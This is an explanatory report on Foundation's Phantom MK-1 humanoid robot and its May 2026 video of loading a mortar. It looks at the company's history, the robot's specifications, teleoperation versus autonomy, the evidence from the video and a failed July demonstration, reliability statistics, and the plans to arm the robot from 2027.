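# Foundation's May 2026 video of a Phantom humanoid robot loading a mortar

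## Foundation, the Phantom robot and the task of loading a mortar

Foundation Future Industries (Foundation) is a San Francisco company that builds humanoid robots, which have two legs and two arms and are roughly the size of an adult. In May 2026 it released a video of its first model, the Phantom MK-1, loading a mortar, a short tube that fires explosive rounds in a high arc. The company wants armies to use such robots, at first for carrying and inspecting things and later for fighting. In July 2026 its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said that tests of weapons options could begin in 2027. How far the video supports that plan depends on what the robot is, who or what controls it, and how much of a mortar crew's work is loading.

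### From car plants to defence

Pathak, Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc founded the company in 2024, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). Pathak trained as an electrical engineer and previously co-founded and ran Synapse, a financial services firm that filed for bankruptcy in 2024. *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a Time report reprinted in the Ugandan magazine The Independent, describes LeBlanc as a 14-year veteran of the US Marine Corps with more than 300 combat missions. The company raised $11 million from its first investors in August 2024. Another round in early 2025 brought the total to about $21 million, according to Sacra's company profile, *Foundation*. Eric Trump, a son of the US president, later became an investor and adviser.

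Foundation built its robots quickly because it bought much of what it needed. In John Koetsier's *Terminator?*, an interview recorded at Thanksgiving 2025, Pathak said that the company had acquired an AI research lab in Munich and a hardware firm that made good actuators, the motor-and-gearbox units that move a robot's joints. Foundation had a working upper body by January 2025 and a walking robot later that year. By November, two robots were working in a production cell at a car plant.

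Pathak's targets were far higher than this. Koetsier described the plan to him as 100 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027, and Pathak answered that 2025 would end somewhere above 40. Ten months later, a picture caption in Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026) gave the number deployed so far as around 10. Robots built and robots deployed are different counts, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other. The company also says its MK-1s helped make more than 24,000 vehicles in 2025, according to a news summary in the job site Simplify's *Chief Designer* listing. With a couple of robots in one cell, that presumably means the vehicles passed through a line where a Phantom did one of the jobs.

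Accounts differ on when Foundation became interested in defence. Focal News reports that the company first pitched its robots for factories and warehouses, then turned towards the military during 2025. The change surprised some staff, and a former employee told the outlet that at least two people quit over it. In Jan-Erik Asplund's *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, an interview from early 2025, Pathak said he had at first wanted to work only on defence, because he hoped one day to build cities on other planets and thought the military was the best place to learn how. Talks with the Department of Defense then turned up mostly maintenance and logistics jobs, he said, and since factories had similar work, Foundation decided to serve both.

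These accounts are more consistent than they first appear. When Pathak spoke to Asplund, he had maintenance and logistics in mind as the robot's defence work. By November he was telling Koetsier that a robot entering a building ahead of soldiers has to be "first body in and deadly", and that the company was arranging a first pilot of that kind. The former employee also objected to weapons, saying "Nobody was comfortable with it." So Pathak may well have seen the military as a customer from the start, while the job he wanted the robot to do for it changed. The new job also set Foundation apart from its competitors. NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* points out that major robotics companies have pledged not to weaponise their machines.

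### The Phantom MK-1

The MK-1 is about 175 cm tall and weighs about 80 kg. Foundation's website lists its height as 1.8 m, but most published descriptions use the lower figure. The robot's top walking speed is 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk for a human. Miller (2025), in *Ultimate Warrior?*, gave the speed as "nearly 4 mph" after a demonstration at Newsweek's offices.

The payload is less certain. The usual figure is 20 kg, but Foundation's website gives both 20 kg and 40 kg. Pathak told Koetsier that the company understates the number and that the robot can carry over 40 kg "pretty easily". Listings also differ on the number of cameras. Robozaps' marketplace entry, *Phantom MK1*, lists six with nearly all-round vision, and another listing has eight. None of these figures comes from independent measurement, and the catalogue Humanoid.Guide marks its whole entry, *Phantom MK1*, "not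 verified".

Foundation's actuators have very little friction, and a person can push a moving arm backwards without breaking the gears. Pathak described this to Koetsier as a safety feature that also wastes less power and produces less heat. He acknowledged that a gearbox with almost no friction has a little play, known as backlash, and is harder to control precisely once it is moving, which matters for any task that needs careful handling. Pathak considers the trade-off a good one because a humanoid can watch its own hand and correct its movements, while an ordinary factory arm has to hit the same point every time without being able to see.

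The hands are the robot's weak part. In November 2025 Pathak said that they had about 12 degrees of freedom (separate directions in which joints can move), but that the fingers could not spread apart and could only open and close together. This suits the factory job, which was picking up a large part and putting it down somewhere else. In June 2026 a BBC reporter who visited the company found that the hands lacked strength and dexterity and that the robot had "no proper wrists yet". The report, which Hiru News republished, seems to conflict with Foundation's website, which lists a torque for the wrist.

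Sources disagree about whether the MK-1 has a battery. According to the BBC report, it has none, but a caption on Foundation's website mentions batteries in the upper torso, and Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) also places them there. Some specification listings give an estimated running time of two to three hours, while Humanoid.Guide lists the runtime as "not specified". The Time report includes "larger battery packs" among the improvements due in the MK-2, which suggests that the MK-1 had smaller ones. The robots in the car plant drew their power from a cable, since they never had to go far. The design may have room for a battery, with the company often running the robot without one, but that is a guess.

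The BBC reporter also noted that the MK-1 has no protection against dust or water and cannot get up if it falls, limits that matter more outdoors than in a factory. Falls are not rare. The founders did not flinch when a Phantom crashed to the floor, which happened more than once during Time's visit in February 2026.

### Who or what moves the robot

A person can control Phantom from a distance, which is called teleoperation. The natural way to teleoperate a humanoid is to have it copy the operator's body. Chew (2025), in *HTXplains*, describes an engineer at a Singapore government agency who controlled a humanoid by wearing a custom-made exoskeleton. Foundation uses a virtual-reality headset. Jesse Orrall, a CNET reporter, tried the controls in San Francisco, and Hamamoto, writing for the consultancy Timewell, described the procedure. The operator calibrates the system to his or her own hands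 and body and double-taps to take control, after which the robot's hands follow the operator's almost at once. Another double-tap ends the session. In such a demonstration the operator makes all the judgements, including when to grip and when to let go.

The alternative is software that has learned the movements from examples. Pathak told Asplund that the problem has two parts. If someone asks a robot for something healthy to eat, a language model of the kind behind chatbots can identify the apple on the table as suitable and list the steps of going to it, picking it up and bringing it over. The language model cannot move the robot's arm, so the robot needs a second program, an action model, to turn each step into motion from one position to another. Pathak considered the first part close to solved, since a company could adapt a free model for it. His team spent most of its effort on the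 action model because he had found no good one off the shelf.

By June 2026 Foundation had a system called Cortex, which Pathak described to the BBC in somewhat different terms. A "reasoning model", trained on examples of a particular task, interprets the goal and draws up a plan. A "world model" then predicts how the surroundings will respond to the robot's actions, such as whether a block will topple if the hand pushes it from one side. Foundation trains the world model on internet videos and on data from the robot's own contact with objects, which is why the reporter, who had expected something like combat, found Phantom playing with coloured children's blocks. She saw the blocks and saw the robot walk, but the account of how Cortex plans and predicts is Pathak's.

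In practice the two methods mix. Pathak told Asplund that when a model makes a wrong prediction on a production line, a person should correct the error by teleoperation so that the line keeps moving. The company then uses the record of that intervention to train the model further. He did not think teleoperation alone could support a large fleet. With one operator per robot on each of three shifts, 10,000 robots would need 30,000 operators. Someone watching the robot may not be able to tell whether a person or software is controlling its movements.

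Autonomy depends on how much the robot senses, decides and does without a person directing it. In the Koetsier interview, Pathak said that military robots would be autonomous "on how, but not on what". The software would work out how to walk and manoeuvre, and a person would decide where to go and where to shoot. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) reported that same month that, according to the company, the robots would not be autonomous at all and their human operators would make the final decision to fire.

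That last safeguard is usually called having a human in the loop. The machine may find a target, but a person has to approve the use of force before it acts. In a looser arrangement, with a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. Pathak told the BBC that he wants humans in the loop, except where firing autonomously might prevent a catastrophe, and he could also see situations in which human approval mattered less. That is a weaker commitment than the one Electronics360 reported seven months earlier.

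### Handling a weapon and using one

Weapons handling differs from weaponisation, whoever controls the robot. Weapons handling means carrying, passing or loading weapons and ammunition without choosing a target or deciding to fire. One example is carrying ammunition to soldiers, which Assembly Magazine listed among the jobs Pathak foresees. Weaponisation means fitting or training a robot to use a weapon against a target. Pathak imagines such a robot going first into a building and, "at some point", pulling the trigger.

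A robot can handle weapons or be weaponised with or without autonomy. A teleoperated robot that shoots someone is weaponised even though a person made every decision, while a fully autonomous robot that only delivers crates of shells is not. Pictures are a poor guide to whether a robot is weaponised. When Time's reporter visited, Phantom was brandishing a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 rifle, but a robot that holds a gun for a photographer is still only handling it. Pathak made the same distinction when he told the BBC that the company's pilot with the US military covers handling weapons but not firing them.

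### What a mortar crew does

Mortars let infantry hit targets they often cannot see, such as those behind a hill or a row of buildings. An observer elsewhere who can see the target reports its location, and someone uses the report to work out how the crew should aim. A handful of soldiers usually operate the mortar. A leader passes on the orders, a gunner aims the tube, others bring up and prepare the ammunition, and a loader puts each round into the tube on command. The observer then reports where the rounds fell, and the gunner corrects the aim.

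Loading is a narrow part of firing a mortar. It doesn't involve choosing a target or calculating anything, and the loader repeats the same short movement for as long as the crew keeps firing. When a trained crew is in a hurry, the loader has only seconds between rounds.

Rounds for the lighter mortars that infantry carry weigh only a few kilograms, well within even the lower payload figure for the MK-1. The harder part for a robot is holding a smooth object securely, aligning it with an opening barely wider than itself, and letting go at the right moment. A hand whose fingers all close together can probably manage the grip. Without proper wrists, the robot has to align the round by moving its arm and body, whose joints have a little play and depend on the cameras for correction, so it would probably be slow.

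Loading a mortar is also closer to firing it than the word "loading" suggests. In the common type of mortar, the loader drops the round in at the muzzle, and it fires when it reaches the bottom of the tube, without anyone pulling a separate trigger. A robot that loaded a live mortar of this type would make the movement that sets off the shot, even though people had chosen the target, aimed the tube and given the order. Because the decision to fire belongs to someone else, the robot's task would still, but only barely, count as weapons handling.

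## What the May 2026 video shows and what it leaves out

The main published description of the video is very short. In *Killer robots are on the horizon*, a Washington Post report, Duncan (2026) wrote that Foundation released footage in May of Phantom loading a mortar, and that the robot "moves gingerly". Duncan did not give the exact release date, where the company posted the video, its length or its caption. Egypt Independent's *Armed robots, new military technology backed by Washington* (2026), a summary published the day after the Post's report, describes the robot as "carrying a mortar shell" with "extreme caution".

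Carrying a shell is much easier than putting one into a tube, so it matters which the robot did. Duncan's wording is the better evidence because Egypt Independent was paraphrasing the Post. Focal News also reports that the company has demonstrated the robot loading mortar shells, although that may refer to more than one occasion.

The robot was almost certainly a Phantom MK-1. The file name of the lead picture in ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) translates as "A Phantom MK-1 loads a mortar". The picture may have been taken on another day, but Focal News reported in November that the MK-2 had not yet made its public debut, which leaves only the MK-1.

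To complete a load, the robot has to grasp the round, lift it, carry it to the muzzle, line it up with the tube, let go, and move its hands out of the way. Duncan's word "loading" implies that Phantom at least brought a round to the tube. It doesn't establish whether the robot picked up the round by itself or took it from a person, who could have placed it in the robot's hands at the right angle. Nor does it establish how cleanly the robot let go or what happened next.

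### Who or what controlled the robot

Neither Duncan nor Egypt Independent says whether a person was steering Phantom. Foundation could have used the virtual-reality controls that Orrall describes in *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, but there is no evidence that it did.

The robot could also have replayed a recorded movement. If the crew put the mortar and the round in the same marked places every time, the robot could repeat one sequence of joint positions with hardly any need for vision. Factory arms have worked like this for decades. On film, a replayed movement can look just like one the robot planned itself.

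Full autonomy would be the most impressive explanation, but it looks the least likely. A month after the video, the company was still gathering data by having Phantom play with children's blocks, according to Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*. This suggests that general skill with unfamiliar objects was some way off, though it doesn't rule out autonomy in the video, because the company could have trained a model on one narrow task by then.

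The robot's careful movement doesn't show which explanation is right. An operator who can see the round but can't feel its weight will move slowly, and so will software that keeps stopping to correct itself. Shifting the mortar half a metre while the robot was carrying the round would be a more useful test. A replayed movement would miss the tube, while an operator or a capable program would adjust. Telling those two apart would require a view of the operator's station or a log of the commands sent to the robot.

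### Whether the round was live and whether the mortar fired

If the round was live and the mortar was the common drop-fired kind, loading it would also have fired it. Duncan mentions the loading but no shot, and a reporter writing about armed robots would probably have mentioned one. This is weak evidence that the mortar did not fire on camera, because Duncan described the video in only a few words.

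If the mortar did not fire, the simplest explanation is that the round was inert, like those soldiers use for drill. The round could also have been real and the mortar disabled. Some light mortars have a trigger, so a round can sit at the bottom of the tube until someone fires it. Or the video may stop before the robot lets go of the round. The word "live" is also imprecise, since armies have practice rounds that fly like real ones but carry little or no explosive.

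Duncan does not say where Foundation filmed the video. The location would help show whether the round was live or inert. The US Army says one type of 120 mm round can kill anything within 60 metres of where it lands and throw fragments up to 600 metres. Nobody can fire such a round outside a proper range, so a video shot in a workshop would almost certainly show an inert one.

The robot's pace is another reason to doubt that the round was live. Once released, a round takes about a second to slide down the tube and fire, and the loader's hands must be clear of the muzzle by then. Human loaders practise releasing the round and clearing their hands as a single quick movement. A robot can bring the round up slowly, but it must withdraw its hands quickly if the mortar is about to fire. Foundation may have taught Phantom to do that part fast, but then "gingerly" would not accurately describe the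 whole loading process.

It is also unclear who aimed the mortar. Aiming was necessary only if the round was live. If it was, people had presumably set up the tube beforehand, since neither account mentions Phantom adjusting it.

### The report of live fire near Las Vegas

In June 2026 the financial blog ZeroHedge ran a headline about live-fired mortars at a Las Vegas range. The headline could refer to the May video, a longer cut of the same session, or a later event.

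Duncan's report, published in July after the headline, dates the footage to May and doesn't mention Las Vegas or live fire. If Foundation had by then released a film of its robot firing a real mortar, that would have been an obvious thing to include in an article about arming robots. So the May video probably doesn't show that. The omission is weaker evidence about whether live firing took place at all, since a company can hold a demonstration at a range without releasing all of the footage.

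The company's US military pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them. That limit doesn't settle the matter, because a private demonstration at a range would fall outside the pilot, and Pathak might count dropping a round into a tube as handling.

For now, the May video and the Las Vegas report are best treated as separate claims. A date and place for the video, or a recording from the range with the same robot, mortar and surroundings, would connect them. Without either, the headline is not evidence that the mortar fired in May.

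### Editing, speed and the number of attempts

Duncan does not say whether the video is one continuous shot. A cut between the grasp and the release could hide a dropped round, a person straightening the robot's grip, or an hour of adjustments. A continuous shot would rule these out for the attempt the company chose to publish.

Foundation could also have changed the video's playback speed. Robotics companies often speed up their videos, and the careful ones print the factor on the screen. If Foundation sped this one up, Phantom was even slower than it looked. A company trying to sell a robot to soldiers has little reason to slow the video down.

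Even an honest, unedited shot of a success leaves out the failed attempts. A success rate is the share of attempts that a robot completes under stated conditions, and one published success gives almost no information about it. If Phantom succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A robot that fails nine times out of ten (*p* = 0.1) therefore has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, which a film crew could record in an afternoon.

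The video could show a robot that loads mortars reliably or one that rarely succeeds. Focal News reports that the MK-1 failed to complete the task in 15 minutes during a July visit, which fits the second possibility better.

The video may also leave out some of the support the robot had. Developers often hang a humanoid from a frame so it can't fall, and an MK-1 running without a battery would have needed a power cable. The handling would still be real, but it is easier for a robot on a safety line than for one standing freely on rough ground.

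### Why the task is hard for a humanoid

Putting a round into a mortar combines several things that humanoid robots do badly, though a person who has never seen a mortar could probably do it on the first try.

The first difficulty is the fit, because the gap between the round and the tube is only on the order of a millimetre. This gap lets the air out as the round slides down. Roboticists call this kind of task peg-in-hole insertion and have studied it for decades, because small errors of angle make it fail. With one millimetre of play along ten centimetres of the round's body, the round can tilt only about half a degree before it touches both sides of the tube. If a robot then pushes harder, it can wedge the round in place.

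The shape of the round makes loading easier. The tail goes in first and is narrower than the body for much of its length, so the robot can position the round less precisely for the first few centimetres. Once the round is in line, gravity pulls it down the tube. Phantom's low-friction joints may also help, because the arm can give way a little when the round touches the rim, which lets the rim guide the round in. A stiff factory arm would need special equipment to do this.

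Phantom's weak hands are less suited to the job. A human loader feels the round slip and tightens their grip without thinking. Phantom relies heavily on its cameras for these corrections, but its hands and the round can block their view of the muzzle as the round meets the tube. A person controlling the robot through an ordinary headset has the same problem, because the headset provides images but no sense of touch.

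Loading a mortar also tests the robot's balance. A four-kilogram round held half a metre in front of an 80 kg robot moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 2.4 centimetres, which a humanoid can absorb by leaning back slightly. A 120 mm round weighs around 14 kg, and at the same distance it moves the centre of mass more than seven centimetres, a large part of the distance from ankle to toes. When the robot lets go, the load disappears at once and it has to undo the lean. Pathak pushed Phantom around the room to show the BBC reporter how stable it was. Recovering from a push is a related skill, but loading also requires the robot to hold the round steady over a narrow opening while it balances.

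Going slowly makes almost all of this easier. Suppose the robot needs a tenth of a second to notice an error and begin to correct it. A hand moving at 50 centimetres per second travels five centimetres in that time, enough to miss the tube, while one moving at five centimetres per second travels only five millimetres. Slow movement also makes collisions gentler, because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. A sensible engineer would start slowly with this task, especially with people nearby or a live round in the robot's hands.

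### How the pace compares with a human crew's

The US Army has published firing rates for a 120 mm mortar that it tested at Yuma Proving Ground, mounted on the back of a light military vehicle. The mortar can fire up to 16 rounds in the first minute, or one every 3.75 seconds, and then four rounds per minute for extended periods, or one every 15 seconds. Because these rates describe what the weapon allows, they are closer to the most a good crew could achieve than to what an average crew does. Crews of lighter mortars can generally fire faster because the rounds are easier to lift.

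Duncan gives no timings for Phantom, so an exact comparison isn't possible. If the robot took a minute to load each round, it would load ten in ten minutes, while the Army's mortar could fire 52 in that time and 72 in the 15 minutes of the July visit.

A robot moving gingerly is very unlikely to manage a round every four seconds. The slower rate of one round every 15 seconds is more realistic, and a slow-looking robot might reach it after some improvement. In those 15 seconds, Phantom would have to turn, take a round, bring it to the tube, line it up, let go and move its hands away, and it would have to do this repeatedly without a mistake.

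A crew that is still correcting its aim has to wait for each round to land. A mortar round can stay in the air for half a minute, so a loader who takes 20 seconds may not delay anyone. Loading speed matters more in the first burst of fire for effect, because the people under it take cover within seconds and a slow loader loses most of the advantage of surprise. The crew may also want to move before anyone fires back.

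It is hard to judge Phantom's ability from its slowness without knowing the cause. Foundation may have set a low speed limit for safety, which engineers could quickly raise. If the robot had to move slowly to hold the round steady or find the tube, going faster would require better hands, sensing or software. A recording of the same task at several speeds, including failures, would show which explanation is right.

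Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran of 11 years who now runs a robotics laundry start-up, had a different complaint after watching a video of the mortar demonstration. "You don't need a humanoid robot for that," he told Focal News, and suggested an automatic turret. Patterson has a point about loading. A mechanism bolted to the mortar stays in a fixed position relative to the muzzle, doesn't have to balance and can be much faster. Phantom's possible advantage is that it could load a mortar built for human hands and then do something else, but a video of a single load can't demonstrate that.

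### What Pathak said it pointed towards

Duncan contrasts the robot's careful movements with Pathak's expectations. The Post writes that Pathak "can envision a future of autonomous weapons", with robots that make quick decisions on the battlefield. Egypt Independent's summary makes this stronger, saying Pathak asserts that the video "foreshadows" such a future. The Post doesn't use that word or report that he called the video evidence for his forecast. The safer reading is that he described what he hopes to build, and that Duncan noticed how much it differed from what the robot was doing.

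The video shows little about the quick decisions. A robot could become excellent at loading a mortar without getting any better at telling a soldier from a farmer, and a computer can decide quickly even in a slow body. Pathak's example, as Duncan reports it, is a robot that has less than a minute to act and could save lives. That robot would have to decide and act within the minute, and the video tested only its movement, which was slow.

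## The attempt to repeat the task before visitors in July 2026

Two months after the video came out, Phantom tried and failed to load a mortar in front of visitors. Focal News mentions the attempt briefly in an article dated 14 November 2026, calling the loading "a task it failed to complete in 15 minutes during a July visit". The article doesn't name the visitors, describe the set-up, or report where the robot got stuck or how Foundation explained the failure.

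The article may well be condensed from someone else's reporting, so its account of the visit is probably second-hand. It has no individual byline, appeared four months after the visit, and quotes an email from LeBlanc without naming the recipient. The account is nevertheless specific about the model, the month and the number of minutes.

"Failed to complete in 15 minutes" could mean that Phantom made one very slow attempt that was still going when the visitors gave up, or that it dropped several rounds. It could also mean that the engineers spent most of the time restarting the robot after it crashed, in which case the visitors learned little about its ability to load a mortar.

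The likely cause of the failure also depends on how the robot was controlled. A practised operator wearing a headset can see a mistake and try again, so 15 minutes of failure under teleoperation would point to the robot's hands and wrists, or to the operator's inability to feel what the robot was touching. Software trained on one arrangement of the room, or a replayed movement, could fail because someone had put the mortar in a slightly different place, but the engineers could have fixed that quickly by moving it back.

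No one has reported that the robot's weak hands caused the July failure, though they are the most obvious possible cause. In *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, Pathak called the hand the big engineering hurdle, because it has to be dexterous and reliable without being too heavy, too expensive or too hard to manufacture. But the robot also can't get up after a fall, so other limitations could explain the 15 minutes lost.

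### What one success and one failure can show

The May video and the July failure are compatible. A genuine success on film proves that the task is possible for the robot. At least once, its arms reached far enough, its fingers held the round and it stayed upright. That is useful to know because many robots could not load a mortar however often they tried, but it shows only that the success rate is above zero.

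The earlier example of a robot that succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts is an illustration, not an estimate for Phantom. Such a robot has an 88 percent chance of at least one good take in 20 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 44, so a patient company can nearly always get its video. In a single attempt in front of visitors, the same robot has a 90 percent chance of failing. A weak robot would therefore naturally produce both a good video in May and an embarrassing visit in July.

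The July failure doesn't prove that Phantom is unreliable, since a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time would still fail about one in ten single-attempt visits.

Suppose Phantom is either a strong robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time or a weak one that succeeds 10 percent of the time, and that both seemed equally likely at the start. The video hardly helps to tell them apart, because in 20 takes the strong robot is practically certain to produce a good one and the weak robot has an 88 percent chance. The July failure, if it was a single attempt, is nine times as likely to come from the weak robot. Together, the video and the failure raise the probability that the robot is weak from 50 percent to about 89 percent. Nearly all of that increase comes from July, when Foundation could not pick the best of 20 visits as it could pick its best take in May.

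These figures are also only an illustration, and the reasoning has some weaknesses. It assumes two kinds of robot, but real robots don't divide so neatly. Foundation may have changed the software between May and July, and the new version may have been worse at this one task. Selective reporting can also work against the company. A journalist writing about exaggerated claims has a good reason to mention a failure, while a visit that went smoothly may never be reported.

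Knowing how many attempts Phantom made in those 15 minutes would help a lot in estimating its success rate. If it tried five times and failed every time, a 90 percent success rate would be almost impossible to believe, since a robot with that rate would fail five times in a row in only 1 of 100,000 sessions. A robot that succeeds half the time would do so in about 3 percent of sessions, and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time would do so in 59 percent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true within one short session. A badly calibrated camera, for example, would spoil all five attempts, and five failures with one cause provide little more evidence than one failure. Even a detailed account of that visit would therefore leave the success rate quite uncertain.

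### Why a task with several steps fails so often

A robot can be good at every step of a job and still usually fail at the whole job. Suppose loading a mortar takes eight steps: the robot finds the round, grasps it, lifts it, carries it to the mortar, finds the muzzle, lines up the round, lets go and withdraws its hands. If each step works 90 percent of the time (again, an illustration and not an estimate for Phantom), the chance that all eight work is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent.

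Multiplying like this is correct if each 90 percent refers to the attempts that reached that step. Developers often find it easier to test the steps separately, for example by starting the alignment test with the round already at a perfect angle in the robot's hand. In a full attempt, errors from earlier steps carry over. A slightly crooked grasp still counts as a grasp, but then ruins the alignment four steps later. Good scores on eight separate tests can therefore make the whole task look easier than it is.

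Second tries make success much more likely. If the robot notices every failed step and can repeat it once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole task about 92 percent. After touching the rim of the tube, Phantom could back off and line up the round again. A round on the floor is harder to recover from, because the robot has to find it, bend down and pick it up without toppling. If it topples, people have to stand it up again. The robot cannot retry after letting go of a live round in a drop-fired mortar.

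Without second tries, a robot needs to succeed about 98.7 percent of the time on each of the eight steps to complete the whole task 90 percent of the time, and about 99.87 percent to complete it 99 percent of the time. The failure rate at each step would have to fall from one in ten to roughly one in 76 for the first target and one in 800 for the second. The improvement from a robot that can make a good video to one that a mortar crew could rely on may be much larger than the improvement that made the video possible, and almost none of it would be visible in a video.

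### Whether the technology is a decade behind expectations

Focal News quotes Giuseppe Loianno, who runs the Agile Robotics and Perception Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that the gap between what the market expects and what the technology can provide is "a decade or even more". His research is mainly on small flying robots, not robot hands, but his field is getting machines to sense and move well outside tidy conditions. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and emeritus professor at MIT, similarly estimates that it takes ten years or more to get from a solid laboratory demonstration to first deployment.

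Loianno was comparing the technology with the market's expectations, so whether he is right depends partly on what those expectations are. Some are extraordinary. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*, reported in September that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, hopes to see robots resembling humanoids in combat within six months and wants an attack without foot soldiers within twelve. Neither aim requires a robot as capable as a soldier. But if buyers expect a battlefield humanoid to replace an infantryman, a ten-year gap between the technology and their expectations is easy to believe.

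A decade sounds too long for a narrow task in a fixed place. A robot could learn to load one kind of mortar on one kind of flat ground well before any robot can clear a building. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) similarly distinguishes specialised from general use. It describes humanoids as promising for specialised industrial and healthcare roles, but lists cost, complexity, energy efficiency, safety and the quality of training data as remaining obstacles to widespread adoption. It also ties the speed of progress to good data and to how well developers combine large trained models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Progress could therefore be fast if the data improve, but the review doesn't support any particular number of years.

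In *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, Pathak predicted that engineers could solve the main hurdles within a few years and that humanoids could carry out complex missions, such as extracting a target, within five to ten years. Ten years is also the low end of Loianno's forecast. The two disagree most about the next two or three years, when Foundation wants to test weapons and sell robots.

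The big manufacturers seem to side with the optimists. Pearl (2026) wrote in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* that Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, expects to move on to making humanoids on a large scale, and that Hyundai would then use them in industry. Pearl was plainly sceptical about the industrial use, introducing it with "Supposedly". Such plans show that serious companies are willing to invest on the assumption that there won't be a ten-year delay, at least for factory work. But these plans are part of what the market expects, so they can't settle whether the expectation is right.

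Success rates for humanoids doing fiddly work with their hands, measured the same way each year, would be better evidence. A drop from one failed step in ten in 2025 to one in 100 in 2026 would make Loianno's estimate of a decade look far too pessimistic. The estimate would look about right if success rates rose only when developers simplified the task. Foundation has contributed little such evidence. Robotics Press' *$24M for a Humanoid Robot With No Public Reliability Data*, an unsigned article, counted "zero published reliability metrics" for the MK-1.

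In November 2026 Foundation presented the MK-2 together with Cortex II, a new version of its control software that learns physical tasks by watching people do them. According to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), the company says that 60 demonstrations may be enough for the system to learn an operation. If so, that is an important advance, because a mortar crew could record 60 one-minute loads in an hour and the company could retrain the robot for another mortar the next day. But the figure does not measure how often the robot succeeds after training. A robot that succeeds half the time would be useful for very different things than one that almost always succeeds.

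### What a convincing test would report

A test could settle the question for mortar loading if it recorded the number of attempts, the success rate, every human intervention, the conditions, and the time taken for each round. Foundation could probably collect this data in a week with the robots it already has.

The testers should fix the number of attempts before they start and count all of them, including abandoned ones. Otherwise they can stop after a lucky run. The number also has to be fairly large. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, or 90 percent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. With 90 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 83 to 94 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 attempts, a robot would have to load about 300 rounds without a failure. That is a modest requirement for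 a machine that will handle explosives next to people.

"Success" also needs a definition. For inert rounds, a sensible one would be that the round slides fully into the tube and the robot's hands are clear of the muzzle within a set time. Without the second condition, a robot could pass the test even if a live round would have destroyed its hand. It would also be useful to know at which step each failure happened, because failures at the grasp need different repairs from failures at the muzzle.

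Interventions are the easiest thing to leave out. Suppose a robot completes 48 loads out of 50, but a person helps with 20 of those 48. It has completed 96 percent of the loads, but only 56 percent by itself, and a company could advertise the higher figure without lying. With Phantom, the help may be hard to see. When Orrall tried the headset, a double-tap was enough to take control, so someone in another room could correct the robot's grip for a few seconds and hand control back. A log of who was controlling the robot at each moment would record this help. The testers should also count it as an intervention when someone straightens the round on its stand between attempts. A fully teleoperated test would still show what the arms and hands can do, so it would be worth publishing as long as the company labels it as teleoperated.

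The conditions should include the weight and type of round, the ground, the light and the weather, and whether the robot had a power cable or a safety frame. Someone from outside the company should choose where the mortar and the rounds stand, and move them between attempts. If a robot succeeds 95 percent of the time with everything in its usual place but only 30 percent when the mortar is moved 20 centimetres, it has learned a particular movement more than how to load a mortar.

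Finally, the average time per round is not enough, particularly if it covers only the successes. A crew couldn't plan around a robot that usually takes 20 seconds but gets stuck for several minutes on every tenth round, even though its typical time is respectable. The report should give the typical time, the slowest time, and the limit after which an attempt counts as a failure. The July session failed under a 15-minute limit, and probably failed long before that under any limit a mortar crew would accept.

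## Foundation's plan to arm Phantom from 2027 and the arguments over it

In July 2026 Pathak told Euronews Next that he expected to begin testing ways to arm Phantom "as early as next year". The Cypriot newspaper Politis reported in *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, its account of the interview, that the tests would build on the company's pilots in Ukraine.

This is a fairly cautious statement about when testing might start. Testing options could mean as little as having the robot fire a rifle at a range to see whether its wrists withstand the recoil. Before an army could use an armed Phantom in combat, Foundation would have to choose a weapon and show that the robot can use it without endangering the people beside it. A customer would then have to buy the armed robot and train soldiers to work with it. Pathak gave no dates for these steps.

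Foundation doesn't have to wait for the tests to sell robots to armies, and it could sell them hundreds of unarmed Phantoms in 2027. Politis reports that military customers buy a Phantom for roughly $100,000, about what a business pays to lease one for a year.

Politis' headline has combat robots deploying in 2027, but deployment is a much later stage than the one Pathak was talking about. The summary line of Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), that humanoids "may become weapons by 2027", is closer to the quotation but still stronger.

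Pathak gave WIRED a nearer date in the same month, saying that the company was exploring "some kinetic things", meaning weapons, and would probably unveil something within a couple of months. A company can show a robot holding a new weapon before testing it. In November, Foundation presented the MK-2 with its new control software.

### How the date took shape

Foundation's founders had been talking about arming Phantom for months before anyone mentioned 2027. In February 2026 LeBlanc called the robots "great weapons" and compared them to a shotgun, which he said was terrifying in a criminal's hands but a godsend in a sheriff's. But the two Phantoms going to Ukraine that month would be unarmed, according to eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration*.

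In March LeBlanc told Time, whose report The Independent reprinted, that the aim was for Phantom to wield "any kind of weapon that a human can". He also said that humanoid soldiers would be part of America's next conflict, but gave no date. In the same report, Colby Adcock, who runs the military software company Scout AI, thought combat humanoids were probably a couple of years away.

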